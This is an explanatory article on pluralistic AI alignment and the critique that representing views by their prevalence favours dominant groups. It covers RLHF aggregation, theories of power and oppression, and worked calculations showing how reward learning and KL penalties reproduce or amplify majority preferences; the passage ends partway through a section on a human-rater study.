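# Power differences between groups as an objection to pluralistic AI alignment

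## Pluralistic alignment and the objection from power

Pluralistic alignment is an approach to designing artificial intelligence (AI) systems so that they represent diverse human values and perspectives instead of a single averaged preference. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. Most work on it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gave the approach its standard vocabulary, three definitions that surveys of the field still used in 2026.

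Critics who draw on critical theory, feminist epistemology and decolonial thought object that pluralistic alignment treats social groups as equals when they are not. They argue that a system that represents views proportionally, or presents them all side by side, carries over the advantages some groups already have.

### Training on human feedback

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. They then train it on instructions paired with good responses, so that it answers questions instead of continuing the passage. Next, they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model on people's judgments of its outputs. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, trace RLHF from simple robotics and Atari games in 2017 to general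 question answering and chat in 2022.

In RLHF, raters, the people whose judgments train or test a model, see two or more answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers to a question and gives higher scores to the kind raters chose. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on raters' choices, but in their standard form they still pool everyone's choices into one training signal.

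Pluralists object to this pooling. Suppose raters compare two answers on whether a country should cut immigration, one in favour and one against. The raters split, and both camps may have thought hard about it. The reward model still has to assign each answer a single score, and the scores tend to follow whichever camp supplied more of the judgments. A narrow gap between the two scores also doesn't show whether the raters disagreed about values or were careless. Sorensen and colleagues argue that RLHF fits the model to an "average" preference and so treats human variation as noise, when that variation is itself information.

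Sorensen and colleagues also looked for the effect in data. For several families of models, they compared the answers of the base model and its aligned counterpart with people's answers to international opinion surveys. They measured the difference using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions of answers are identical. For Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the distance to US respondents rose from 0.36 before alignment to 0.52 after it, and the distance to Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51. The distance rose in almost every other comparison too. The exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, where they could not confirm that the two versions they tested were a true before-and-after pair.

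However, aligned models sometimes present both sides of an argument. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) reports a test of Meta's Llama 2 on questions with conflicting yes-or-no answers. The base model mostly took one side, while the aligned version mostly gave both sides, with much the same answer each time. Variety had fallen between answers but risen within each answer, so "more pluralistic" can describe opposite changes in the same model. These results come from an earlier generation of models, released by early 2024, but it is still necessary to specify which kind of pluralism is meant.

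### Three forms of pluralism

Under **Overton pluralism**, a system presents every answer to a question that is judged reasonable. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Formally, let *x* be a question, *y* a possible answer, and *R* the set of reasonable question-and-answer pairs. The window for *x* is then *W(x)* = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) ∈ *R*}, and a model *M* is Overton-pluralistic if *M(x)* = *W(x)*. If asked whether the country should cut immigration, such a model would present the case for cutting it, leaving it alone, and raising it, along with any other position inside the window.

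The outcome depends on which answers are included in *R*, the set of reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Developers may add restrictions, for instance on grounds of safety. To identify *R* in practice, the roadmap suggests surveying a population, grouping similar answers, and polling again on which of them are reasonable, with a minimum threshold of support. The evidence criterion could admit a view that hardly anyone holds. But where a dispute is mainly about values, as much of the dispute over immigration is, evidence may settle little, and whether an answer counts as reasonable then depends mostly on how many people agree with it.

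A system with **steerable pluralism** can be set to answer faithfully from a chosen perspective. Given a question *x* and an attribute *a* from a permitted set *A*, the model's answer *M(x, a)* must be consistent with *a* or follow from it. The attribute may be a culture, a school of thought or a particular value. A user could ask for a libertarian answer on immigration, then a Catholic one, then one from a trade unionist worried about wages. A change in the output does not show that the steering has worked. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a model may respond to a demographic label with stereotypes, so a test of fidelity needs independent evidence of what the people in question think.

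Under **distributional pluralism**, the system gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Wu and Bodhwani write this requirement as *P<sub>M</sub>(y | x, g)* ≈ *P<sub>H</sub>(y | x, g)*, where *P<sub>M</sub>* is the model's probability of giving answer *y* to question *x*, *P<sub>H</sub>* is the share of people who give it, and *g* is the reference population. If 55 per cent of that population want less immigration, 30 per cent want no change and 15 per cent want more, the model should give answers in those proportions over many runs. This suits tasks such as simulating a survey, but it is an odd fit for a single user who asks once and gets one answer.

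Choosing the population *g* that a model should match is a political decision, which the notation obscures. Polls of citizens, all residents and recent immigrants would produce three different targets for the same question, and a model could match one perfectly while missing the other two. Sorensen and colleagues raise this as an open problem for general-purpose systems, for which nobody has specified a population.

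### What the roadmap concedes

Sorensen and colleagues anticipated much of the criticism. They list as a limitation that distributional pluralism reproduces opinions in proportion to how common they are, so a common opinion appears often even when it is harmful. They suggest restricting the model to a window of reasonable answers, as in Overton pluralism. This may remove the worst outputs, but it raises the question of who decides which answers are reasonable.

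A badly drawn window can also create false balance, in which a poorly supported position appears equal to a well-supported one. The roadmap proposes that the model state the support or certainty behind each answer, but notes that language models of the time did this badly. If "support" means the number of people who agree, this remedy also makes group size matter again in the one form of pluralism that could otherwise give a small group as much room as a large one.

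Steerable pluralism requires someone to decide which perspectives a user may select, and Sorensen and colleagues admit that this choice can be subjective or arbitrary. They add that broad attributes risk hiding differences among the people they describe. Citing Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist of science, they write that pluralism "may never be completely neutral" but can count as a fairer response. Since they already grant that pluralistic outputs are not neutral and claim only that they can be fairer, a critic who wants to refute them has to show that the remaining unfairness is serious or that another design would leave less of it.

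### The objection from power

The objection combines three logically independent claims, each of which requires different evidence.

**The counting claim** is that weighting views by the number of people who hold them favours dominant groups, meaning groups whose interests and ways of describing the world tend to guide institutions. It applies most directly to distributional pluralism, which is defined as representing views in proportion to their support. It applies to Overton pluralism only in deciding which views fall within the window, since a threshold of support can exclude a small group's view. Views within the window can get equal space however many people hold them. The claim mostly doesn't apply to steerable pluralism, because people can ask for an answer from their own perspective even if few others share it, although polls may influence which perspectives developers make available.

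Pluralists make much the same complaint about ordinary RLHF. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes one-size-fits-all alignment as a "Tyranny of the Majority" in which the preferences of dominant groups suppress minority perspectives, and presents pluralistic alignment as the solution. Critics respond that representing groups in proportion to their size only partly solves the problem. Both sides, though, tend to conflate numerical minorities, which have fewer members than another group but may be powerful, with marginalised groups, which have less social power but may be large. Proportional representation harms marginalised groups that are small, but it may help those that are large if the count is accurate.

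**The claim about discursive power** is that the range of views on offer reflects who gets heard. Discursive power is the ability to determine which views are voiced, understood and taken seriously. The claim applies most to Overton pluralism, whose test of reasonableness relies on what large parts of the population already accept. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, ask for whom an answer counts as reasonable. Ziems and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to pluralistic methods, warn that these methods still define what is "in bounds" and may unintentionally silence marginalised viewpoints. They say researchers should measure this risk, but do not report having measured it themselves.

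The objection also applies to distributional pluralism, but for a different reason. Ratto and colleagues draw on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that people in a field such as medicine or law have unequal authority to say what counts as valid knowledge. If such inequalities shape what people believe, a model that accurately reproduces public opinion also reproduces their effects. Survey design can add to the problem because, as Wu and Bodhwani observe, respondents cannot choose a viewpoint that isn't among the options. A poll on immigration that offers only "more", "fewer" and "the same" cannot record the view that the dispute over numbers distracts from how the country treats the immigrants it has. Steerable pluralism raises a similar worry about which perspectives are available and how developers describe them.

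Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, describes a project that trained an image generator to depict inclusive public spaces. Over two years, with 30 community organisations involved, participants produced 634 initial concepts. Workshops reduced these to six criteria, including safety, comfort and accessibility, and majority voting then turned judgments on the criteria into pairs of preferred and rejected images. People favoured the retrained model's images more often than the original's, but many comparisons came out neutral. Mushkani suggests that some of those neutral verdicts may reflect disagreement that a choice between two images cannot express. The case shows how much selection can happen before any votes are counted, though it does not show that the method failed, and Mushkani does not say that it did.

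Little research has examined how far real systems exclude marginalised views from the Overton window, so the extent is hard to judge. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by the form of pluralism they pursue and by the people whose judgments define success. Only four dealt with Overton pluralism, and all four measured it against the population as a whole. None tested whether different countries or social groups would draw the window differently, which is the evidence that the claim about discursive power needs. Wu and Bodhwani's search followed a fixed protocol and may have missed relevant work.

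**The neutrality claim** is that declining to take sides between a stronger and a weaker party benefits the stronger one. It applies to all three forms of pluralism, since each lets the system avoid giving its own verdict. The clearest case is Overton pluralism. An answer that gives equal space to citizens who want deportations and to the immigrants who would face them leaves existing law unchanged, which critics say favours the people the law already serves. Steerable pluralism leaves the choice to the user, however powerful. Distributional pluralism reports the balance of opinion without comment on how it arose. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the criticism to general-purpose models as such, whose "veneer of universality" conceals the particular perspectives built into them. But even-handed treatment may be a large improvement for a group that usually gets none, so the claim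 depends heavily on what the system would otherwise do.

Most of these arguments come from three intellectual traditions. Critical theory, defined broadly enough to include both Jürgen Habermas and Bourdieu, studies how power shapes institutions and beliefs that seem natural or impartial to the people who live with them. Feminist epistemology holds that social position affects what people can know. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) applies this idea to AI, arguing that making judgments uniform can exclude standpoints essential to knowledge, not just useful variety. Decolonial thought examines coloniality, the hierarchies of power, knowledge and value that outlast formal colonial rule. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) raises a related worry, predicting that a scoring scheme written by one research community will mark down reasoning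 from Indigenous and Global South traditions.

Defenders of pluralistic alignment answer mainly by changing whose views are represented and how much weight they get. Sorensen and colleagues already allow developers to assemble a "jury" of raters that amplifies chosen voices, such as those of users who face more harassment in an online community. Developers can combine the jurors' scores by rules ranging from a simple average to maximin, which picks the option under which the worst-off does best. Ratto and colleagues propose weighting contributions by expertise, equity and institutional role as well as by prevalence. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) calls for diverse voices to have real influence over how developers define and evaluate alignment, and warns that attempts to diversify datasets can expose marginalised communities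 to monitoring and exploitation.

These replies do not all answer the same claim. Reweighting can correct how views are counted, but, as Wu and Bodhwani note, it cannot recover a perspective that was missing from the start. Answering the claim about discursive power therefore requires changing who takes part and who sets the categories. Weighting in favour of weaker groups also deliberately gives up neutrality, and the developer needs some way to identify those groups.

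## What makes a group powerful or marginalised

Theorists disagree about how to tell which groups are weaker. The power at issue is power over other people. According to the political theorist Steven Lukes (2012), one party has power over another if it can affect the other's interests for the worse. Parents and teachers have power too, but they are supposed to use it to benefit those under it.

### Three dimensions of power

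In his book *Power: A Radical View*, Lukes distinguishes three ways of exercising power. The most visible is winning open disputes. Robert Dahl and his colleagues studied this in New Haven, Connecticut, in work published in 1961, by checking whether the preferences of a plausible ruling elite regularly prevailed on key issues. Different groups won on different issues, so the researchers concluded that the city had no ruling elite and that power there was distributed pluralistically. A similar test for a language model would check which raters' preferences the trained model's answers tend to match.

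Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that Dahl had looked only at issues that reached open conflict. Powerful people can also keep a complaint off the agenda, by censoring it or using procedure to block it, which leaves no decision to study. If tenants want rent control but landlords keep the city council from voting on it, a study of council votes would miss the landlords' power. In AI, whoever writes the questions and answer options that raters see has comparable control over the agenda.

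Lukes added a third dimension, in which power shapes what people want. People in a low position may come to see it as natural or even beneficial, and so never form a complaint. This can happen without anyone intending it, for example when people censor themselves because they anticipate how the powerful would react.

Evidence for this third dimension is hard to get. Contented people give the same survey answers whether or not power shaped their contentment, and anyone who claims that people misjudge their own interests needs an independent view of what those interests are. The political scientist James Scott doubts that subordinate people are so easily misled. Drawing on studies of slavery, serfdom, untouchability and colonial rule, he argues that they feign consent in public to survive, and express their dissent out of sight of the powerful, for instance in religious and ritual life.

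If Scott is right, anonymous surveys, or interviews that the group itself runs, could recover what people really think. But if Lukes is right, even a candid answer may reflect others' power, or an "adaptive preference", a desire adjusted to what seems feasible.

### Oppression and authority

Lukes explains how power works but doesn't say which groups lack it. Iris Marion Young (2014), in *Five Faces of Oppression*, a chapter that goes back to her 1990 work on justice, starts from groups that US social movements described as oppressed. They include women, Black Americans, American Indians, old people, working-class people and disabled people. Young finds no single set of criteria that fits them all. She proposes five conditions instead, any one of which is enough for a group to count as oppressed:

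- Exploitation is a steady transfer of the results of one group's labour to another group. One of Young's examples is farming in which women produce goods, men take them to market, and the men often keep the whole income.
- Marginalisation is exclusion from useful participation in social life, especially of people whom the labour market cannot or will not use.
- Powerlessness means having to take orders while rarely having the right to give them.
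- Cultural imperialism occurs when a dominant group's experience and culture become the norm, so that other people's seem deviant or partial.
- Violence includes attacks on members of a group and harassment of them.

Young's "marginalisation" is therefore only one of the ways a group can be marginalised in the broader sense. All five conditions can arise from ordinary habits, rules and markets among well-meaning people, so oppression does not require anyone to plan it. But Young holds that for every oppressed group, some other group is privileged in relation to it.

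Young's account also depends on what counts as a group. She calls a set of people sorted by an attribute, such as eye colour or the car they drive, an aggregate. Clubs, companies and political parties are associations, which people usually choose to enter. Members of a social group share an identity and a history, and typically find themselves in the group without having joined it. Young uses this distinction to answer the philosopher George Sher, who argued that there are as many groups as there are combinations of people, so singling out a few is favouritism. The distinction also matters for rater data, because labelling raters "woman, aged 60" places them in an aggregate but doesn't show whether they share an outlook.

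Bourdieu found that authority in fields such as medicine and law is unequal, and this authority belongs to the positions people occupy. People in a field have different amounts of economic, cultural and social capital, roughly money, education and connections, and they compete over what counts as legitimate. Ratto and colleagues give the example of a patient with worsening chronic pain who faces a six-week wait for a specialist and can't afford more time off work. A clinician, an administrator and a patient advocate would each treat different facts as decisive. Counting their opinions would miss that the clinician's judgment may bring the appointment forward, while the patient's alone probably won't.

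Expertise can justify unequal authority. Most patients, for example, want a doctor's opinion on a drug dose to count for more than their own. Unequal authority is open to objection when it extends beyond expertise, as when a clinician also decides how much lost income a patient should accept. Anyone who proposes weighting contributions by position has to distinguish these cases.

### Size and power

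A group's size and its power can vary independently, as these examples show:

| | More social power | Less social power |
|---|---|---|
| **Larger group** | Citizens, compared with recent immigrants | Black South Africans under apartheid |
| **Smaller group** | White South Africans under apartheid; the very rich | A small persecuted caste or religious group |

A rule that protects minorities and a rule that corrects for power would both favour a small persecuted caste or religious group, but they conflict in other cases. Black South Africans were a large majority under apartheid, so a rule that gives extra weight to smaller groups would have favoured the white population that ruled them. It would also favour the very rich. Women make up about half of most populations and would gain little or nothing from it, although Young counts them among the oppressed. A rule that corrects for power would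 give extra weight to Black South Africans under apartheid and to women, but not to the very rich.

Human rights organisations face the same problem. *Who Are Minorities?*, from the United Nations staff college (UNSSC), notes that international law has no agreed definition of a minority, though the groups states recognise as minorities are typically non-dominant. A definition quoted by The South Asia Collective requires a minority to be both smaller in number and non-dominant. This excludes the very rich, who are dominant, but also Black South Africans under apartheid, who were a majority. Minority Rights Group (1991), a research charity, avoids excluding oppressed majorities by including "minority or majority groups suffering discrimination" in its aims. A United Nations fact sheet justifies treating minorities differently where this promotes effective equality, so the group's situation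 is the main consideration.

A small hate group is harder to classify. It is a numerical minority, so a rule based on size would amplify it. It may also have little discursive power, because most people refuse to take its views seriously, so a rule that corrected only for that would amplify it too. Young's categories offer a way to avoid amplifying it, since a hate group is an association that people join because of their opinions, and its members may well belong to a dominant social group.

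However, the line between associations and social groups is not always clear. Young lists churches as associations but treats US Roman Catholics as a social group, and a persecuted sect might resemble a hate group on this test. The relevant difference is that people shun the hate group because it wants to harm others. Drawing that distinction requires a moral judgment, which a measure of power cannot replace.

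### Outnumbered, under-sampled or discounted

Critics who say that an AI system ignores a group may be making any of three complaints, each with a different remedy. The first is that the group is **outnumbered**. If a group makes up 10 per cent of both the population and the raters, and developers take every judgment at face value, it is still outnumbered nine to one whenever everyone else disagrees with it. Recruiting more raters in the same proportions won't help, but a different rule for combining their judgments might. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* makes this complaint about RLHF, although the method's supporters often call its averaging "democratic".

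If the group supplies only 2 per cent of the raters, it is **under-sampled**. A standard correction multiplies the weight of each of the group's judgments by five and scales down everyone else's slightly, so that the group counts for 10 per cent again. But if there are 1,000 raters, 20 people now stand in for 100, and any view that none of those 20 holds is still missing.

A group may also be **heard but discounted**. For example, after this correction, a quality filter might discard half of the group's judgments because they differ from the majority's, and discard nobody else's. The group's judgments would then make up about 5 per cent of the total, although the recruitment records would look correct.

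A group's views can be discounted even when no filter removes them. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites research on data annotators who depend on the work for income and follow strict instructions under close supervision. Their labels are more likely to reflect the client's views than their own. Hiring more annotators from the same group would change little if they all had to follow the same instructions. Branford and Kraft use Young's concepts to draw a similar distinction between marginalisation, which is exclusion from recognised participation, and powerlessness, which is participation without authority over its terms.

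### Power in AI development

Branford and Kraft apply Young's theory to benchmarks, the standard datasets and scoring metrics that developers use to compare AI systems. They argue that benchmarking involves four of the five faces of oppression, and mention an indirect link to the fifth, violence, only in a footnote. Researchers work to raise scores, but large companies are best placed to turn the gains into products, which Branford and Kraft call exploitation. Teams without enough computing power are marginalised. Users who have to take the scores on trust are powerless, and so are researchers who can compete but cannot set the terms. Cultural imperialism occurs when one community's standard of a good answer is treated as neutral.

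Branford and Kraft also describe how a biased benchmark can affect the models it tests. Training data is expensive to collect and label. If a benchmark mostly tests knowledge about the West, data from elsewhere won't raise a model's score, so developers have less reason to pay for it. The model then serves people elsewhere less well, while its high score suggests that it is accurate. As evidence of the bias, they cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which over-represented men and Western locations. They do not measure how much biased benchmarks change what data developers collect.

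The argument is more convincing for some groups than for others. Data annotators fit Young's idea of powerlessness well, but credentialed researchers fit it poorly because Young defines powerlessness by contrast with professionals. Branford and Kraft acknowledge that they are extending the concept. A small laboratory is also an association in Young's sense, so its disadvantage in a competition is not obviously the oppression of a social group.

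Branford and Kraft then ask who is responsible, using the philosopher Maeve McKeown's three kinds of structural injustice. Structural injustice is **pure** if it results from many people acting acceptably with no ill intent. It is **avoidable** if powerful agents could change the structure but fail to, as when rich states leave people homeless. It is **deliberate** if powerful agents maintain the structure for their own gain, as when multinationals lobby to keep garment workers' wages low. Branford and Kraft classify benchmarking as avoidable. They argue that nobody designed it to cause harm, but that the harms are now foreseeable and the leading companies can change the system.

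A company could reply that it would lose customers if it alone abandoned the usual tests. Branford and Kraft accept that collective action will be needed, so the leading companies may be able to avoid the injustice together but not alone. Filling a gap in a rater pool is simpler, because a developer that knows about the gap can often pay to fill it without waiting for competitors.

*Relative Principals* describes power more narrowly, as informational asymmetry. It separates "shareholders", who build, deploy or profit from an AI system, from "stakeholders", whom the system affects. The two groups overlap, but the paper predicts the most serious misalignment where they are distinct. Developers, firms and regulators have privileged access to the system's design and data, while the people affected often cannot inspect the model, challenge its decisions or influence its objectives.

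A predictive policing system, for example, may be well aligned with the police department's aims but badly misaligned with residents' interests. It is intended to reduce crime, but it learns from arrest records, which measure police activity better than they measure crime. Neighbourhoods with more police produce more arrests, so the system sends still more police there, and the next round of data appears to confirm the prediction. Residents bear the consequences but have the least ability to correct the model.

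One advantage of this account is that outsiders can partly check it by finding out whether affected people can see the data or appeal a decision. But information is only part of power, and the police could keep using the system even if residents obtained the arrest data and proved that the feedback loop existed. The categories are also rough. *Relative Principals* lists end users among the shareholders, though most chatbot users know little about how developers trained the model.

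### Ranking groups by power

Correcting for power requires someone to decide which of two groups has less of it. A cautious rule would rank one group below another only if it were worse off on at least one of Young's five faces of oppression and no better off on the others. This rule would leave many pairs of groups unranked. Young argues that financially comfortable old people can still be marginalised, because society gives them little useful to do. She also argues that waitresses are exploited, though they are not excluded from work. To rank these two groups, a developer would have to decide how much exploitation is as bad as a given amount of marginalisation. Young offers no way to make that comparison, and calls arguments over whose oppression is graver "fruitless disputes".

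People also belong to several groups at once, and Young points out that the same person can be privileged in one respect and oppressed in another. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's term "intersectionality" describes how two forms of disadvantage can combine into something that neither produces alone. Suppose a firm hires white women for its office and Black men for its factory, but no Black women. Separate checks on the number of women and Black people it employs might find nothing wrong. A rater pool can likewise have the right shares of women and Black raters but include no Black women. Checking combinations of categories would reveal the gap, though each added category leaves fewer raters in each combination.

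When a group's judgments are given extra weight, its most powerful members may also be the ones who gain influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Politics* records the charge that identity politics has been subject to "elite capture". If a developer gives women's judgments more weight but recruits mainly well-paid graduates, the extra weight may do little for women in low-paid work.

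A group's power can also change with time and place. Young notes that Roman Catholics in the United States are no longer an oppressed group. The authorities in Vichy France gave a separate status even to Jews so assimilated that they had no specifically Jewish identity. Hindus are a large majority in India and a small minority in Pakistan, so a single worldwide weight for Hindu raters would be wrong in at least one of those countries. Power also varies by topic. A surgeon may have great authority over medical questions and very little over immigration policy.

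Michel Foucault's work suggests a more basic objection, that it may be misleading to treat power as something one group holds over another. As Lukes explains, Foucault saw power as operating through individuals and shaping who they become. Young draws on Foucault but still compares groups. She argues that widely dispersed practices can oppress people without a ruler directing them, and still leave some groups worse off than others.

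These difficulties make a single ranking of all groups implausible, but the objection to pluralistic alignment needs only narrower comparisons. One example is that immigrants facing deportation have less influence than citizens over which answers about deportation count as reasonable in a particular country. Such comparisons can be well supported even when nobody can say whether immigrants in general have less power than disabled people in general. But developers of a model used worldwide would have to make a great many of these comparisons and revise them as circumstances changed.

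## How weighting views by numbers favours the larger group

The counting claim starts from how many raters each group has. Anyone with the data can count them, whereas ranking groups by power requires contestable judgments. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers, X and Y, to a question about immigration. Seventy belong to a group whose members choose X nine times in ten, and the other 30 belong to a group whose members choose Y nine times in ten. How often the trained model answers Y depends heavily on how the developer combines these choices.

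### Votes, shares and scores

Under majority vote, the developer labels X the better answer because most raters chose it. The training data then look as if all 100 raters had agreed, and a model that follows them never answers Y. The effect is weaker with smaller panels. If three randomly drawn raters vote on each comparison, X wins about 73 per cent of the comparisons, although it gets only 66 per cent of the individual choices.

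Distributional matching keeps the smaller group's view in the output, but it could match either of two shares. The smaller group, which usually prefers Y, makes up 30 per cent of the raters. Y gets 34 per cent of the choices, with 27 points coming from the smaller group and 7 from the larger group, which occasionally chooses Y. A developer who wants to represent people would aim for 30 per cent, but one who has only anonymous choices can't tell which group they came from and would aim for 34.

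Pooled reward learning, the standard method in RLHF, turns the choices into scores. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that links the probability of a choice to the difference between two scores. If *r*(X) is the reward for answer X, and X ≻ Y means that a rater chooses X over Y, then

*P*(X ≻ Y) = *e*<sup>*r*(X)</sup> / (*e*<sup>*r*(X)</sup> + *e*<sup>*r*(Y)</sup>).

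Equal scores give a probability of one half. In general, the gap between the scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)). In the example, the pooled preference for X is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so the reward gap is ln(0.66/0.34), which by coincidence is also about 0.66.

This gap of 0.66 fits neither group. The larger group's choices alone would give a gap of about 2.2 in favour of X, and the smaller group's would give the same gap in favour of Y. The developer would also get 0.66 from 100 raters who all leaned mildly towards X, so once the choices are anonymous, a sharp split between two camps looks the same as mild agreement. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls the imaginary person described by pooled scores a "mythical" user.

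### Reproducing a majority and amplifying it

So far the smaller group has lost little, since a gap of 0.66 still corresponds to choosing Y 34 per cent of the time. The bigger loss can come in the next step, when an algorithm adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. Developers penalise the model for moving too far from a reference model, normally the version that existed before this step. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, multiplied by a coefficient λ that the developer chooses. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from the known solution to this problem:

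*π*(*y*) = *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) *e*<sup>*r*(*y*)/λ</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>*j*</sub>) *e*<sup>*r*(*y*<sub>*j*</sub>)/λ</sup>.

Here *π*(*y*) is the probability that the trained model gives answer *y*, *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) is the reference model's probability, and the sum runs over all possible answers. If X and Y are the only answers and the reference model gives each half the time, the odds of X against Y become (0.66/0.34)<sup>1/λ</sup>. When the coefficient λ is 1, the odds match those among the raters' choices, so the model answers Y 34 per cent of the time. When λ is 0.1, the odds are raised to the tenth power, from about 1.9:1 to about 760:1, and the model answers Y about 0.13 per cent of the time.

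With no penalty, the model would always give the majority's answer, even if the split were 51–49, as in an example from Xiao and colleagues. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that a tiny shift in opinion past 50% would then switch the model from always giving one answer to always giving the other.

At a coefficient of 1, the model in the example reproduces the majority, and at 0.1 it amplifies the majority. Under-sampling the smaller group is a separate problem. Suppose the population is still split 70 to 30, but the developer recruits 90 raters from the larger group and 10 from the smaller one. The pooled preference for X rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

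| | 70 and 30 raters | 90 and 10 raters |
|---|---|---|
| **Pooled preference for X** | 66% | 82% |
| **Model answers Y, coefficient 1** | 34% | 18% |
| **Model answers Y, coefficient 0.1** | 0.13% | about 1 time in 4 million |
| **Model answers Y, majority vote** | never | never |

These problems need different corrections. Tripling the weight of the ten under-sampled raters, and scaling the others down to match, would bring the pooled preference back to 66 per cent. But with a coefficient of 0.1, the model would still answer Y only 0.13 per cent of the time. Raising the coefficient to 1 without reweighting would end the amplification but leave Y at 18 per cent, because the ten raters would still have too little weight.

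Developers have a good reason to amplify some majorities. If 99 per cent of choices favour a polite answer over an insult, a model that reproduced those proportions would insult one user in a hundred. A low coefficient removes minority choices that are mistakes, but it also removes considered minority views.

Real reference models are not uniform, so the result depends on the text they were trained on as well as on the raters. With a coefficient of 1, if the reference model gives X 80 per cent of the time, the trained model answers Y 11 per cent of the time. If the reference model instead gives Y 80 per cent of the time, that figure rises to 67 per cent, and the smaller group's answer becomes the more common one. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call "preference collapse", the reference model almost never gives one of the answers, and training barely raises its frequency even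 if many raters prefer it.

To see whether this happens in practice, they sampled pairs of answers from two small models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and OPT with 1.3 billion. The reference models very often put nearly all the probability on one answer in the pair, while the reward models' preferences were more evenly spread. Replacing the usual penalty with one that rewards variety cut a measure of the mismatch by 29 per cent for Llama 2 and 41 per cent for OPT, so part of the mismatch came from the penalty. However, collapse need not follow divisions between social groups. They suspect that differences in the answers' length contribute, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive words or word parts, and so usually shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer.

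These formulas favour whichever group supplies more of the choices, whether or not that group holds power. If Black South Africans under apartheid had made up 70 of the 100 raters, the same method would have amplified their view. To conclude that counting favours dominant groups, critics also need to show that those groups supply most of the choices.

### More than two answers

With more than two answers, pooling doesn't always favour the larger group. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled reward learning ranks answers by their Borda count, an answer's average chance of beating the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, random pairs of answers and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores.

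Suppose 55 raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, and 45 rank them Y, Z, X. A majority prefers X to each of the others, so X wins 55 per cent of its comparisons. Y wins 45 per cent of its comparisons with X and all of those with Z, for an average of 72.5 per cent. Learning from the pooled comparisons therefore gives Y, the smaller group's favourite, the highest score. The larger group doesn't get its favourite because it ranks Y second, while the smaller group ranks X last.

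This protection is fragile. If the developer removes Z from the comparisons, X wins 55 to 45, so whoever chooses the candidate answers can change the winner without changing anyone's opinion. The larger group can also win by ranking Y last, even if its members don't think Y is the worst answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

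### What the choices leave out

Pooled choices carry some information about how strongly people feel. If the 70 raters in the first example cared little and chose X only 55 per cent of the time, the pooled preference for X would be 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.415, so Y would win even though most raters leaned towards X. But pooled choices reflect strength of feeling only if people who care little also choose inconsistently. Someone who always picks the answer they slightly prefer produces the same data as someone with a great deal at stake.

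Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. Suppose 80 of 100 customers are high-income and each gains one unit from this change, while each of the other 20 loses ten. The change does 200 units of harm and only 80 of good, but RLHF still produces it because most customers prefer it.

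Gölz and colleagues call this kind of loss **distortion**. It is the ratio of the best average utility that a model could give its users to the average utility that the trained model actually gives them, in the worst case. They assume that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with a parameter *β*, which is higher the more reliably people choose what benefits them more. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

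(*β*/2) × (1 + *e*<sup>−*β*</sup>) / (1 − *e*<sup>−*β*</sup>).

For *β* = 5 this is about 2.5, so in the worst case even the best method gives users only about 40 per cent of the average benefit possible. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a policy that no rival policy beats on average, reaches this limit. For large *β*, the worst case for standard RLHF is at least about twice as bad, and it can get exponentially worse as *β* increases when the model must stay close to a reference model.

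These results concern worst cases and the average user, so they don't show that RLHF usually harms minorities. A high average can also hide a badly served group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that NLHF's guarantee for the whole population does not extend to subgroups. They try to close this gap with a method that gives each group its own guarantee. But distortion is still a problem for anyone who thinks all users matter equally, because the average in its definition gives every user's benefit the same weight.

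### What happens with human raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of raters and the treatment of disagreement change a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who gave 27,375 ratings of answers to gender-related prompts. Each participant rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale. The answers came from a model without safety filters so that some would be offensive. Raters of the same answer disagreed in about 85 per cent of cases.

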